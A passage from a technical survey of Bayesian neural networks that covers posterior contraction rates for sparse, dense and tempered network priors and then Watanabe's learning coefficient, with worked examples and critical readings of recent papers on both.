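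They take the result to mean that the prior's influence never disappears completely in large Bayesian networks. The experiments are too artificial to support that conclusion strongly. The 1,000 settings were constructed from the observed outputs, so the "prior" already depended on the data, and it contained only settings that fit well. A continuous prior might also fill the gaps between the peaks with intermediate predictions. That would change the shape of the uncertainty, though a Gaussian around any one peak would still be too narrow. The result also applies to networks that grow along with their data and inputs, so it doesn't show how quickly predictions improve when the inputs stay the same and only the data increase.

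## How fast the posterior concentrates on the true function

If the number of inputs stays fixed while the amount of data grows, the predictions of a suitable Bayesian neural network do narrow, and statisticians have proved how quickly. They assume that one true function generated the data and ask how fast the posterior probability concentrates around it. They also call this posterior contraction, but it is different from a loss of variance in the weights. The rate involves a count of dimensions that keeps growing with the data.

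### Shrinking balls

Suppose each output is f₀(x) plus Gaussian noise, where f₀ is fixed but unknown. The distance ‖f − f₀‖ between two functions is the root mean square of their difference, taken over the training inputs or over the distribution that the inputs come from. The posterior contracts at the rate ε_n if

P(‖f − f₀‖ > M_n ε_n | D) → 0

as n grows, for every sequence M_n that tends to infinity, however slowly. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, use this definition. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, use a slightly stricter one, with a fixed large number M in place of M_n. In both, nearly all the posterior probability ends up in a ball around f₀ whose radius shrinks about as fast as ε_n. Since M can be any size, a rate describes how the radius shrinks but not how large it is at a given n.

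For a linear model, the rate follows from earlier results. If the true weights come from the prior, a draw from the posterior differs from the true function at the training inputs by 2σ²γ/n in mean square. Half of this is posterior variance and half is squared error in the posterior mean. The rate ε_n is therefore √(γ/n), or √(k/n) once the data determine all k directions. Up to a constant, nε_n² equals the number of determined directions.

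### A count that grows with n

A smooth function has no fixed k. Its smoothness β limits how abruptly it can change. For β up to 1, the function's values at two points a distance r apart differ by at most a constant times r^β. For β = 2, its slopes at the two points differ by at most a constant times r.

One can find the best possible rate by dividing the input space, a unit cube with d dimensions, into cells of width δ. There are δ^(−d) cells. Within each, a simple polynomial (a plane, if β = 2) misses the function by about δ^β. Each cell contains about nδ^d data points, so noise adds a squared error of about 1/(nδ^d). Small cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when

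δ = n^(−1/(2β+d))

which gives

ε_n = δ^β = n^(−β/(2β+d))

and the number of cells is

δ^(−d) = n^(d/(2β+d)) = nε_n²

So nε_n² is again a dimension count, this time the number of cells that n data points can support. For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, ε_n is 0.1 and there are 100 cells with 100 points each. (A plane over four inputs has five coefficients, so there are about 500 fitted values, but rates ignore such constants.) The count rises to 1,000 with a million data points and keeps growing, because more data always resolve finer detail.

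No method can achieve a better exponent for all functions of smoothness β at once, which is why statisticians call this the minimax rate. It deteriorates quickly as inputs are added. For β = 2 and n = 10,000:

| Inputs d | ε_n | nε_n² | Factor by which n must grow to halve ε_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 6 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 100 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 2,154 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 7,017 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

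Neural networks often have thousands of inputs, so smoothness alone cannot explain why they learn. The more useful theorems assume that the true function has structure beyond smoothness.

### Three conditions

Oguadimma (2026), in *Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data*, lists the usual ingredients of a proof as prior mass, testing, and estimates of the size of the model set. Their roles are easiest to see if we write the posterior probability of the functions far from f₀ as a fraction. The numerator integrates the likelihood ratio p(D | f)/p(D | f₀) over the far functions, weighted by the prior, and the denominator is the same integral over all functions.

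The first condition keeps the denominator from being too small. The prior probability of the functions within ε_n of the truth must be at least

e^(−C nε_n²)

for some constant C. This is a weak demand. With C = 1 and nε_n² = 100, a prior probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ is enough. Functions that close to f₀ typically have a log likelihood no more than about nε_n²/2σ² below that of f₀. The denominator is also the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood of the true function. The condition therefore limits how far the log evidence can fall short of the truth, to about 150 nats in this example if σ = 1.

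The other two conditions keep the numerator small. A test is a rule that uses the data to decide between f₀ and a small ball of alternatives. For a ball at distance Mε_n, there are tests that err with probability at most e^(−cM²nε_n²), where c is a constant. One test has to deal with each ball, so the number of balls needed to cover the model set matters. If it is at most e^(nε_n²), the error probabilities add up to at most

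e^((1 − cM²)nε_n²)

which vanishes when M is large. In a much bigger set, some wrong function would probably fit the noise by luck. The prior may still include functions outside the set if their total probability is small enough, below about e^(−(C+2)nε_n²).

For regression with Gaussian noise the tests always exist, so Polson and Ročková check only the prior mass near f₀, the size of the set and the prior probability outside it. The conditions on prior mass and size conflict, because a larger network can approximate f₀ more closely but can also represent more functions that could fit noise.

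A prior can fail the first condition at the best ε_n, and its posterior can then contract more slowly. Agapiou and colleagues show this for a function of one input written as an infinite series, with a prior that assumes smoothness 3 when the truth has smoothness 1. The best rate is n^(−1/3), but a Gaussian prior on the coefficients gives n^(−1/7). Ignoring constants, the Gaussian prior would need about two billion observations to match the accuracy the best method reaches with 10,000. It is this slow because the true high-frequency coefficients lie many prior standard deviations from zero, where a Gaussian density falls extremely fast. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, gives n^(−1/5), and still heavier tails come close to n^(−1/3). For Laplace and heavier tails, they also prove a matching lower bound, so those rates are not an artefact of the proof.

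### Sparse and dense networks

For a network, the main difficulty is showing that the prior puts enough mass near f₀. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, describe the usual two steps, which are to find one network that approximates f₀ well and then to show that the prior puts enough probability on weights close to that network's.

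Polson and Ročková did this for deep ReLU networks in which most weights are exactly zero. Their prior makes each weight either zero or uniform between −1 and 1. They assume a known bound on f₀, a smoothness β below d, and a depth that grows as log n. Their first theorem gives the minimax rate up to a power of log n, but choosing the width and the number of non-zero weights requires knowing β. Their second theorem replaces these choices with priors that favour small networks and gives the same rate when β is unknown, which is called adaptation to unknown smoothness. They also prove that the posterior probability of having more than about nε_n² non-zero weights goes to zero, so the dimension count here is a limit on the number of connections in the network.

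Few people use sparse priors, because a sampler has to search through an enormous number of patterns of zeros. Kong and Kim proved the first near-optimal rate for dense networks with independent Gaussian priors, the standard choice. Previously known approximating networks were either sparse or had weights that grew as the approximation improved, and a Gaussian prior makes large weights too improbable. Kong and Kim constructed dense approximating networks whose weights stay below a fixed bound. Their theorem covers almost any prior with a positive density, uses the ordinary posterior and allows the noise variance to be unknown. It requires a depth proportional to log n, a width proportional to n^(d/(2(2β+d))), and network output truncated at a known bound on f₀. The number of weights scales with the square of the width, so up to logarithmic factors it is nε_n², as many as the data can support.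 To adapt to unknown β, they put an n-dependent prior on the width.

Both teams used spaces of smooth functions, but Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also allow functions that have jumps or are smoother in some inputs than in others. If the smoothness in input j is s_j, the rate is n^(−s/(2s+1)), where 1/s is the sum of the 1/s_j. For two inputs with smoothness 1 and 4, s is 0.8, and at n = 10,000 the dimension count is about 35. Treating both inputs as having smoothness 1 would give 100. The intrinsic dimension, which they define as the smallest s_j divided by s, is 1.25 in this example.

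The gain is much larger for functions built from simple parts. A sum of twenty one-input functions has the same rate as a single one-input function, so for β = 2 the table's 0.46 becomes 0.025. Lee and colleagues prove this for sparse networks and the ordinary posterior, with adaptation. They assume that the input distribution has a bounded density, that f₀ lies between −1 and 1, and that the noise level lies in a known range. Their results also cover priors that don't set weights exactly to zero, but only if these priors put nearly all their probability extremely close to zero. In one of their examples, on average only one weight in the whole network is drawn from the prior's wide component. The horseshoe, a popular prior for sparse models, does not satisfy their conditions.

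These rates assume noisy observations of the function itself. *Posterior Concentration of Bayesian Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elliptic PDEs* (Zhao and Lu, 2026) studies networks that solve a differential equation from noisy measurements of its source term and boundary values. The source involves second derivatives of the solution, so β − 2 replaces β in the rate. For β = 4 and d = 4, the rate slows from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/4).

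### Tempered posteriors

Several other results concern a tempered, or fractional, posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1. With Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of σ²/η instead of σ². In a linear model, tempering multiplies every h_i by η, so the posterior is somewhat wider than the ordinary one.

The attraction is a much easier proof. Suppose a wrong function differs from f₀ by Δ at one input, and σ = 1. The average of its tempered likelihood ratio over possible observations is

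e^(−η(1−η)Δ²/2)

For n observations these factors multiply, so functions far from the true one contribute little to the numerator on average. The proof needs only prior mass, with no tests and no limit on the size of the model set. The argument fails at η = 1, where the average ratio is exactly 1 however wrong the function is, because a few improbable data sets give the function an enormous likelihood.

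Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, use tempering to handle oversized networks. Every hidden layer has √n units and the depth is slightly more than log n, so there are more weights than data points. Each weight has a heavy-tailed prior, such as a Cauchy distribution, multiplied by a tiny scale, which is below about 10⁻³⁷ at n = 10,000. Almost every weight is therefore close to zero under the prior, but the heavy tail allows a few to be large. The prior behaves much like a sparse prior, but doesn't set any weights exactly to zero. The posterior adapts to smoothness and intrinsic dimension without a prior on the architecture. They prove the same rate for the best approximation to the posterior that treats the weights as independent.

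At n = 10,000, such a network has over 90,000 weights, while Kong and Kim's network needs roughly a thousand for β = 2 and d = 4, ignoring constants. The two posteriors contract at the same rate up to logarithmic factors, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine how fast the function is learned.

In all of these network results, some part of the prior changes with n, although a Bayesian's prior should not depend on how many observations will be collected. The change also breaks the link between the marginal likelihood and prediction, because the marginal likelihood is the product of one-step predictions only if they all come from the same prior. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, October 2026) removes the dependence on n for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Its prior first draws a width k, for example with probability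 2^(−k), and then draws the weights from uniform, Gaussian or Student t distributions that may depend on the width but not on n or β.

A fixed prior must put enough probability near the truth at every level of accuracy. An error of ε needs a width of about ε^(−d/β), and each weight has to be accurate to within some power of ε, which costs about log(1/ε) nats per weight. BIC charges for weights in the same way. The resulting rate is

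ε_n = (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d))

The theorem holds for β up to 1 and only for tempered posteriors. Bounding the squared error also requires truncating the sampled functions at a level estimated from the data. The conditions of Nguyen and colleagues do not control inaccurate networks, including very wide ones, well enough to extend the theorem to ordinary posteriors.

### Functions concentrate, weights need not

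All these theorems are about functions, so they hold even if the posterior stays spread over many equivalent settings of the weights. Kong and Kim use one such equivalence, the rescaling of layers, in their proof.

With Cauchy priors, the loss of variance in the weights isn't defined, since a Cauchy distribution has no finite variance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a hidden unit may be off at every training input, so the data carry no information about its output weight, which keeps its Cauchy prior. The posterior mean of the prediction may therefore not exist at a new input where the unit is on. After the cut-off, the posterior still concentrates on the true function at nearly the best rate, because the distance averages over inputs and regions containing such inputs become rare.

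The posterior over the weights can contract without concentrating on the true function f₀. If we fit a straight line to data from a curve, the posterior variances of the slope and intercept fall as 1/n, but the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting line, which remains a fixed distance from f₀.

This also distinguishes nε_n² from γ, since nε_n² depends on the smoothness of the true function, the number of inputs and n, while γ depends on the particular network, prior and data set. One cannot compute nε_n² from a trained network, or use it to choose between two networks that have the same contraction rate.

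### Ten thousand data points

The logarithms that rates leave in the background are large at ordinary sample sizes. For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, with every constant set to 1 and the smallest power of the logarithm that each theorem allows, the rates are:

| Result | ε_n | nε_n² |
|---|---|---|
| Without logarithms | 0.10 | 100 |
| Castillo and Egels | 0.53 | 2,800 |
| Polson and Ročková | 0.92 | 8,500 |
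| Lee and colleagues | 2.8 | 78,000 |
| Kong and Kim | 8.5 | 720,000 |

The last two radii are larger than the whole range of a function with values between −1 and 1. This doesn't make those methods worse than the others, since the powers of the logarithm partly reflect how carefully each paper bounded the terms in its proof.

The constants are worse. Polson and Ročková rely on an approximation lemma by Schmidt-Hieber. For a function of norm 1 in the same example, the smallest network that the lemma covers has 62 hidden layers of 3,888 units each. The lemma allows up to 51 billion non-zero weights, about 55 times the total number of weights in the network. It guarantees an error below 6.4, but a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1.

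The adaptive prior of Kong and Kim gives width r a probability proportional to exp(−(log n)⁵r²). At n = 10,000, this makes width 2 less probable than width 1 by a factor of about e^199,000. If the best network of width 1 differs from the true function by one noise standard deviation, the data can offset only about 5,000 of those 199,000 nats. The posterior would stay at width 1 until there were several million data points. The theorem is correct, but the prior is unsuitable for data sets of ordinary size.

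The error for a particular function can also fall faster than the theoretical rate, because that rate has to hold for the worst function in the class. Nguyen and colleagues simulated two functions of one input with up to 4,096 data points. For the rougher one, with β = ½, the theoretical squared error falls as n^(−0.5), up to logarithmic factors. Between 2,048 and 4,096 points, the error fell as n^(−0.75), with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.63 to 0.88. The function is rough only at a few isolated points, which probably explains the difference.

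The theorems describe the whole posterior and do not cover the single set of parameter values at which an optimiser stops, or a Gaussian fitted around those values. The result of Castillo and Egels for approximate posteriors is closer to practice, but it assumes that one has found the best approximation of the chosen form.

A good contraction rate doesn't make the posterior's error bars trustworthy either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) treats it as only a prerequisite for a Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which can justify Bayesian intervals. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, both true functions fall to zero in a sharp notch at the centre. None of the four fits they plotted, at 1,024 and 4,096 data points, had a 95% interval that contained zero at the notch. The notch is so narrow that missing it barely changes the root mean square distance between the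 fit and the true function.

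## The learning coefficient, a dimension count for degenerate networks

Effective dimensionality counts directions by their curvature at one point. A linear model has the same curvature everywhere, so the count includes every direction the data constrain. In a neural network, the count can miss directions in which the Hessian is zero but higher-order terms in the loss still narrow the posterior. Such a network is a singular model, meaning that different weights give the same function or the Hessian at the best weights has zero eigenvalues. Sumio Watanabe's theory of these models, developed since the late 1990s, replaces k/2 with the learning coefficient, λ, as the measure of a model's size.

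### Narrowing without curvature

Suppose the true function is zero, the noise variance is 1 and the squared inputs average 2. If a model has one weight w and outputs wx, its expected loss per data point is w² above the minimum, so its total excess loss over n data points is about nw². If it outputs w²x instead, the total excess loss is about nw⁴.

With a loss of nw², the posterior standard deviation is about 0.71n^(−1/2), or 0.007 for 10,000 data points. With nw⁴, it is about 0.58n^(−1/4), or 0.058. The second posterior narrows more slowly, and its width halves only when the amount of data grows sixteenfold.

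The Hessian of nw⁴ is 12nw², which is zero at w = 0 for every n. So h = 0 and γ = 0, and the Laplace approximation leaves the posterior as wide as the prior. But if the prior variance is 1, the true posterior variance at n = 10,000 is about 0.0034, a reduction of more than 99%.

### Counting by volume

λ measures volume instead of curvature. Let K(w) be the expected loss per data point at w minus its minimum, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all weights with K(w) ≤ ε. For small ε,

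V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the condition w² ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/2), so V(ε) = ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The condition w⁴ ≤ ε means |w| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

If K is quadratic in all k directions, the region K ≤ ε is an ellipsoid with k axes, each proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. This makes 2λ, rather than λ, comparable to a count of directions. In simple cases like this, a quadratic direction adds 1 to 2λ, a quartic direction adds 1/2, and a direction that never affects the function adds nothing. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of additional bits of information about the weights needed to halve the excess loss, close to the best weights.

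*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives two rules for combining models with separate weights and independent priors. If K is a sum of terms, their λs add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 3/4. If K is a product, λ is the smallest of the factors' λs. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so rescaling a network's layers does not change λ, though it can change γ.

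### Two weights multiplied together

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has one hidden unit and outputs w₁w₂x. If the true function is again zero, K = w₁²w₂², which is zero along both axes, so the best weights form a cross. Levine (2026) uses this loss as an introductory example in *Math for AI Safety*.

At the centre of the cross every second derivative is zero. The Hessian has rank 0, and γ is zero for any amount of data. The volume is easy to calculate exactly, since K ≤ ε means |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. With a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1,

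V(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 this is 0.056, about 700 times the volume for the ordinary two-weight loss w₁² + w₂².

At another point on the cross, such as (1, 0), moving w₂ changes the function in proportion to the step, and the Hessian has rank 1. At the centre, the Hessian has rank 0. The local version of λ, which uses only the weights near a chosen point, is 1/2 at both points, and the crossing lines at the centre add only the logarithm.

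### The expansion of the marginal likelihood

Leaving noise aside, the likelihood of the weights w is about exp(−nK(w)) times the likelihood of the best weights. Weights with K well below 1/n lose almost nothing, and weights with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the best likelihood times V(1/n). Taking logarithms gives Watanabe's expansion:

−ln p(D) = nLₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + Rₙ

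Here Lₙ is the average loss on the data, w₀ minimises the expected loss, and Rₙ is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model λ = k/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty. For the network w₁w₂x and 10,000 data points, the two middle terms sum to 2.4 nats, whereas the BIC penalty is 9.2.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, lists four conditions for the expansion:

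- The weights lie in a closed and bounded region, so a Gaussian prior needs a cut-off.
- The prior density is smooth. (It must also be positive at the best weights for the values of λ given here.)
- The log likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. Tanh networks qualify, but ReLU networks need a separate argument.
- Near the best weights, the mean of the log likelihood ratio is at least a constant times its mean square. This is true if the model contains the true distribution, but it can fail when a singular model does not.

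The last condition is the least comfortable one, since few people believe that their network contains the truth exactly.

The expansion uses the training loss at w₀, Lₙ(w₀), but w₀ is unknown. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the best-fitting weights fit the training data better than w₀ by k/2 nats on average. In a singular model the difference can be much larger, because the optimiser can search a set of equally good solutions for the one that best fits the noise. Watanabe therefore warns against replacing Lₙ(w₀) with the trained network's loss.

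The learning coefficient λ also appears in the prediction loss. The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step predictions, so the expected loss on the next observation is the expected increase in −ln p(D) when the sample grows from n to n + 1 observations. The λ ln n term increases by about λ/n, and Watanabe proves that the expected loss of the averaged prediction exceeds the minimum by this amount. In the linear model the excess was about γ/2n, so 2λ again takes the place of γ.

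### Between the Hessian rank and the number of weights

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that if the expected loss is analytic, the rank of its Hessian at any local minimum is at most 2λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient at that minimum.

The proof uses a result from singularity theory, the splitting lemma. If the Hessian has rank r, one can choose coordinates u and v near the minimum such that

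K = |u|² + R(v)

where u has r components and R is never negative. Any point with K ≤ ε must then have |u|² ≤ ε. The points that satisfy this second condition have a volume proportional to ε^(r/2), so V(ε) shrinks at least that fast, and λ cannot be below r/2.

An upper limit follows in a similar way. Near a minimum, K is at most some constant times the squared distance from it. The region K ≤ ε therefore contains a k-dimensional ball with a radius proportional to √ε, and λ cannot exceed k/2. Finally, each non-zero eigenvalue adds less than 1 to γ, which gives

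γ ≤ rank ≤ 2λ ≤ k

Muta and Imaizumi checked their inequality on a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. The true function needs only one hidden unit, so there are several ways to make the other one ineffective.

| Weights of the spare hidden unit | Hessian rank | 2λ | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights zero | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| Outgoing weights zero | 21 | 21 | 26 |
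| Both zero | 12 | 14 | 26 |

All three networks compute the same function. The rank is lower than 2λ only when both sets of weights are zero, because the spare unit then affects the output only through products of small weights, as in the network w₁w₂x.

The chain holds only if γ comes from the Hessian of the expected loss at its minimum. In practice people use the training loss at the trained weights, and γ can then exceed 2λ. For example, suppose the network w₁w₂x has 10,000 data points and a = 1, and noise makes the sum of the products x_j y_j one standard deviation above zero, or about 141. The most probable weights are then near (0.084, 0.084) or (−0.084, −0.084) instead of the origin. The Hessian of the summed training loss has eigenvalues of about 280 and 1 there, so γ is 1.5, although 2λ is 1. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the term containing the network's second derivatives,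 gives a γ just below 1.

### How the preferred solution changes with the amount of data

The expansion also applies separately to the neighbourhood of each solution, with that solution's own loss and local λ. The difference between two such expansions gives the log posterior odds of the two neighbourhoods. Wang and Murfet write the odds in favour of solution A over solution B as

log odds ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

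where L is the average loss at each solution. If the losses are equal, the solution with the smaller λ gains ground as n grows. If they are not, the better fit eventually wins, since n grows faster than ln n.

Suppose A has λ = 10, and B has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.001 nats per data point.

| n | A's gain from smaller λ (nats) | A's loss from worse fit (nats) | Log odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
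| 1,000 | 69 | 1 | +68 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 10 | +82 |
| 100,000 | 115 | 100 | +15 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 122 | 200 | −78 |

Up to 10,000 data points, more data strengthens the preference for A, the worse-fitting solution. The preference later reverses fairly abruptly, with about 10,000 extra data points near the crossing taking the odds from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 against it. In a real data set, the crossing could come noticeably earlier or later. If B gives the true function and the noise is Gaussian, random variation in the fit has a standard deviation of about 15 nats near the crossing, enough to move it by about 17,000 data points. Terms the formula omits, such as the prior density around each solution, also shift the crossing.

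Watanabe calls these changes phase transitions. They occur in the settled posterior as n varies, so they don't describe a network moving between solutions as it trains on a fixed data set.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Calculating λ by hand requires algebraic geometry that is practical only for small models. λ can instead be estimated by sampling from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power β below 1. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the density of K under the prior is proportional to K^(λ−1). The tempered likelihood multiplies this density by exp(−nβK), which gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

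Watanabe sets β to 1/ln n. The average of nLₙ under this posterior then matches the negative log evidence, −ln p(D), in its two leading terms, so it can be used as an estimate of that quantity, known as WBIC. WBIC can be computed without knowing the true distribution. In a numerical comparison, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) found that WBIC was closer than BIC to the leading terms when the model had more weights than necessary. Both still differ from −ln p(D) by an amount that does not vanish as n grows.

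The estimate of λ improves slowly with more data. When the model contains the true distribution, the estimate's standard deviation is at most √(λ/(2 ln n)), apart from smaller terms. For λ = 10, this bound is 0.60 with a million data points and 0.43 with a trillion. For some models, including regular ones, this source of error disappears.

For a trained network, researchers want the local λ at the trained weights w*. Wang and Murfet describe the usual method, which samples from a density proportional to

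exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (g/2)|w − w*|²)

and multiplies the average excess of Lₙ over Lₙ(w*) by nβ. The term with g keeps the samples near w*. It also affects the answer. In a quadratic valley with summed curvatures h_i, the precision of the samples in direction i is βh_i + g, and the estimate comes out as

½ Σ βh_i / (βh_i + g)

This is half an effective dimensionality, with βh_i in place of h_i and g in place of a. For the four directions with h = 99, 9, 1 and 0, and n = 100, the true λ is 1.5. The method gives 1.48 with g = 0.01, 0.90 with g = 1 and 0.43 with g = 10. So in this case the method measures γ again, with a prior that the user picks. A very small g removes the bias but lets the samples drift to other solutions.

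Most researchers sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to every step, and they must also choose its step size and number of steps. For networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, Muta and Imaizumi took 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 and discarded the first 750. A direction with precision q needs a total running time (steps times step size) of roughly 1/q before the samples spread out properly. Their total was 0.75, so the samples had little time to spread along weakly curved directions. They found that their estimate of 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations, which is useful because the eigenvalues of these networks fade gradually towards zero and give no clear rank. But the estimate can come out too low, so it is not a guaranteed limit even if the true 2λ is.

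### Checks where the answer is known

In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao (2026) compared BIC with the exact marginal likelihood in linear models with six weights. Redundant weights reduced the number of directions that affect the predictions to r, so λ = r/2. The gap between BIC and the exact log evidence should therefore change by −(6 − r)/2 for each unit of ln n. With r = 1 the predicted slope is −2.5, and Rao measured −2.50. With r = 3 the prediction is −1.5 and the measurement was −1.49. Replacing k/2 by λ brought the slope to between 0.01 and 0.07 for every r. (Rao's proposition has the opposite sign, but the measurements have the right one.)

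Rao also described the same three-dimensional subspace with three vectors and then with six. The exact log evidence hardly changed, from −297.53 to −297.76, but the BIC fell from −293.80 to −301.75. Anyone relying on BIC would have preferred the three-vector description by a factor of nearly 3,000. These experiments show that k/2 is wrong, but they can't show that λ is better than the Hessian rank, because 2λ equals the rank in every linear model.

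The two differ more in networks with a hidden layer. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived a limit on λ that works like a shopping trip. Take a network with one input, one output and H tanh units without added constants:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(u₁x) + … + v_H tanh(u_H x)

Let the true function be zero and consider the point where all weights are zero. Expanding tanh in powers of its argument gives

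f(x) = x Σ v_i u_i − (x³/3) Σ v_i u_i³ + …

The coefficient of each power of x contains u_i raised to an exponent, and these exponents are 1, 3, 5 and so on. The upper limit on 2λ is the number of these exponents, taken in increasing order, that add up to H, the number of incoming weights. If only part of the last exponent fits within H, it counts as that fraction of a term. The count can be at most the number of outgoing weights, which is also H.

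In the following examples, 2λ is the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to the number of hidden units. One unit gives 2λ = 1, which matches the λ = 1/2 of the network w₁w₂x. Four units give 2λ = 2, because 4 = 1 + 3. A hundred units give 2λ = 10, because 100 is the sum of the ten odd numbers from 1 to 19, although the network has 200 weights and the Hessian has rank 0. For one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with values of λ that Miki Aoyagi had already calculated exactly.

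The same network also outputs zero when all its outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights are a hundred different positive numbers. Each outgoing weight then controls an independent curve, and 2λ is 100. With enough data, the posterior puts far more mass near the all-zero solution than near this one.

With several inputs, Kurumadani's upper bound on λ can be higher than the exact value. For a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a true function of zero, the bound is d²/2, but the exact value is 3d²/8 when d is even. For d = 10, the network has 200 weights and 2λ is 75, while the bound gives 100. Kurumadani leaves deeper networks to future work.

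### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new data badly for a long time, until its test accuracy rises sharply. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proposes that the network moves from a memorising solution with a high λ to a generalising solution with a lower one.

They trained networks with one hidden layer and squared activations to add two numbers modulo a prime p, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by p. In the main experiment, p was 53, the hidden layer had 1,024 units, and they repeated the training with 100 random seeds. Throughout training, they estimated λ from the training data alone. While training accuracy stayed near its maximum, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out data improved.

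They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. It followed the λ estimate closely until the network had generalised, then began to rise while the estimate kept falling. This can easily happen because the trace grows if a few determined directions become steeper, even if the number of determined directions falls. Cullen and colleagues did not compare λ with γ, which, like λ, changes little when a steep direction becomes steeper still. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether γ would have worked just as well.

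Their formulas fit the proposal less well than the measurements do. For the memorising solution they derive a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 at these settings. For the generalising solution, the formula gives

λ = ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896

which is higher, and nearly half the number of weights. Part of the reason is that the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, so the two values belong to different models. The late formula can't be right for this task anyway. There are only 2,809 pairs of numbers to add and 53 outputs for each, so the Hessian at zero loss has a rank of at most 148,877, whereas the formula implies a rank of 161,792. Cullen and colleagues do describe it as a reference value that can be too high, for example if many hidden units duplicate each other. Measured values of λ grew linearly with p and with the width of the hidden layer, as the formula predicts,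 but linear growth is a much weaker test than agreement on the value.

### Finite data and gradient training

λ describes the limit of infinite data, and a finite data set may be nowhere near it. Suppose K = w⁴ + 0.000001w². Very close to zero the quadratic term is larger, so λ = 1/2. But the quartic term dominates until K falls to about 10⁻¹², and with fewer than about a trillion data points the posterior narrows as if λ were 1/4. The Hessian does no better. With a million data points and a = 1, it gives a posterior variance of 0.33, when the true value is about 0.0003. The hundred tanh curves have the same problem on a larger scale. They are so similar that most of their hundred curvatures are minute, and a real data set would determine only a few of them.

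Another objection is that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior. Watanabe's λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, and a single trained network can do considerably worse because it fits more of the noise. Levine considers the link between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent an open problem. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis that training finds the solutions the posterior favours.

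Wang and Murfet tested this hypothesis on networks that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They removed from the training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting. A network could then classify all its training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. They calculated that adding strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end would raise λ for the nesting solution. When they added these strings, the estimated λ rose for the nesting solution and barely changed for the counting solution. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. Average accuracy on the removed strings, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly, fell from 31% to 0.4%.

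A second set of added strings was meant to raise λ for the counting solution. Instead, the estimates fell for both solutions, but more for nesting. More networks then learned to nest, and accuracy rose to 50%. With both sets of strings, more networks learned the solution whose λ had fallen relative to the other, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the extra strings could also have changed which rule is easier to find early in training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of λ.

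Muta and Imaizumi avoid the question of sampling by proving an upper bound on the test error of any weights close enough to a global minimum of the expected loss, however training reached them. The bound is the training error plus several terms, and the main one is proportional to √(λ/n). Its constant is so large that, with 2λ = 14 as in their linear network and the term's other constants set to 1, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until there are about 129,000 data points.

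## Estimating the marginal likelihood of a deep network

The learning coefficient describes how the marginal likelihood behaves as n grows. To compare two particular networks, or two prior widths for the same network, one needs its value on the data at hand. Most researchers use the Laplace approximation, which applies the formula for the linear model at the trained weights ŵ:

ln p(D) ≈ ln p(D | ŵ) − (a/2)|ŵ|² − ½ Σ ln(1 + h_i/a)

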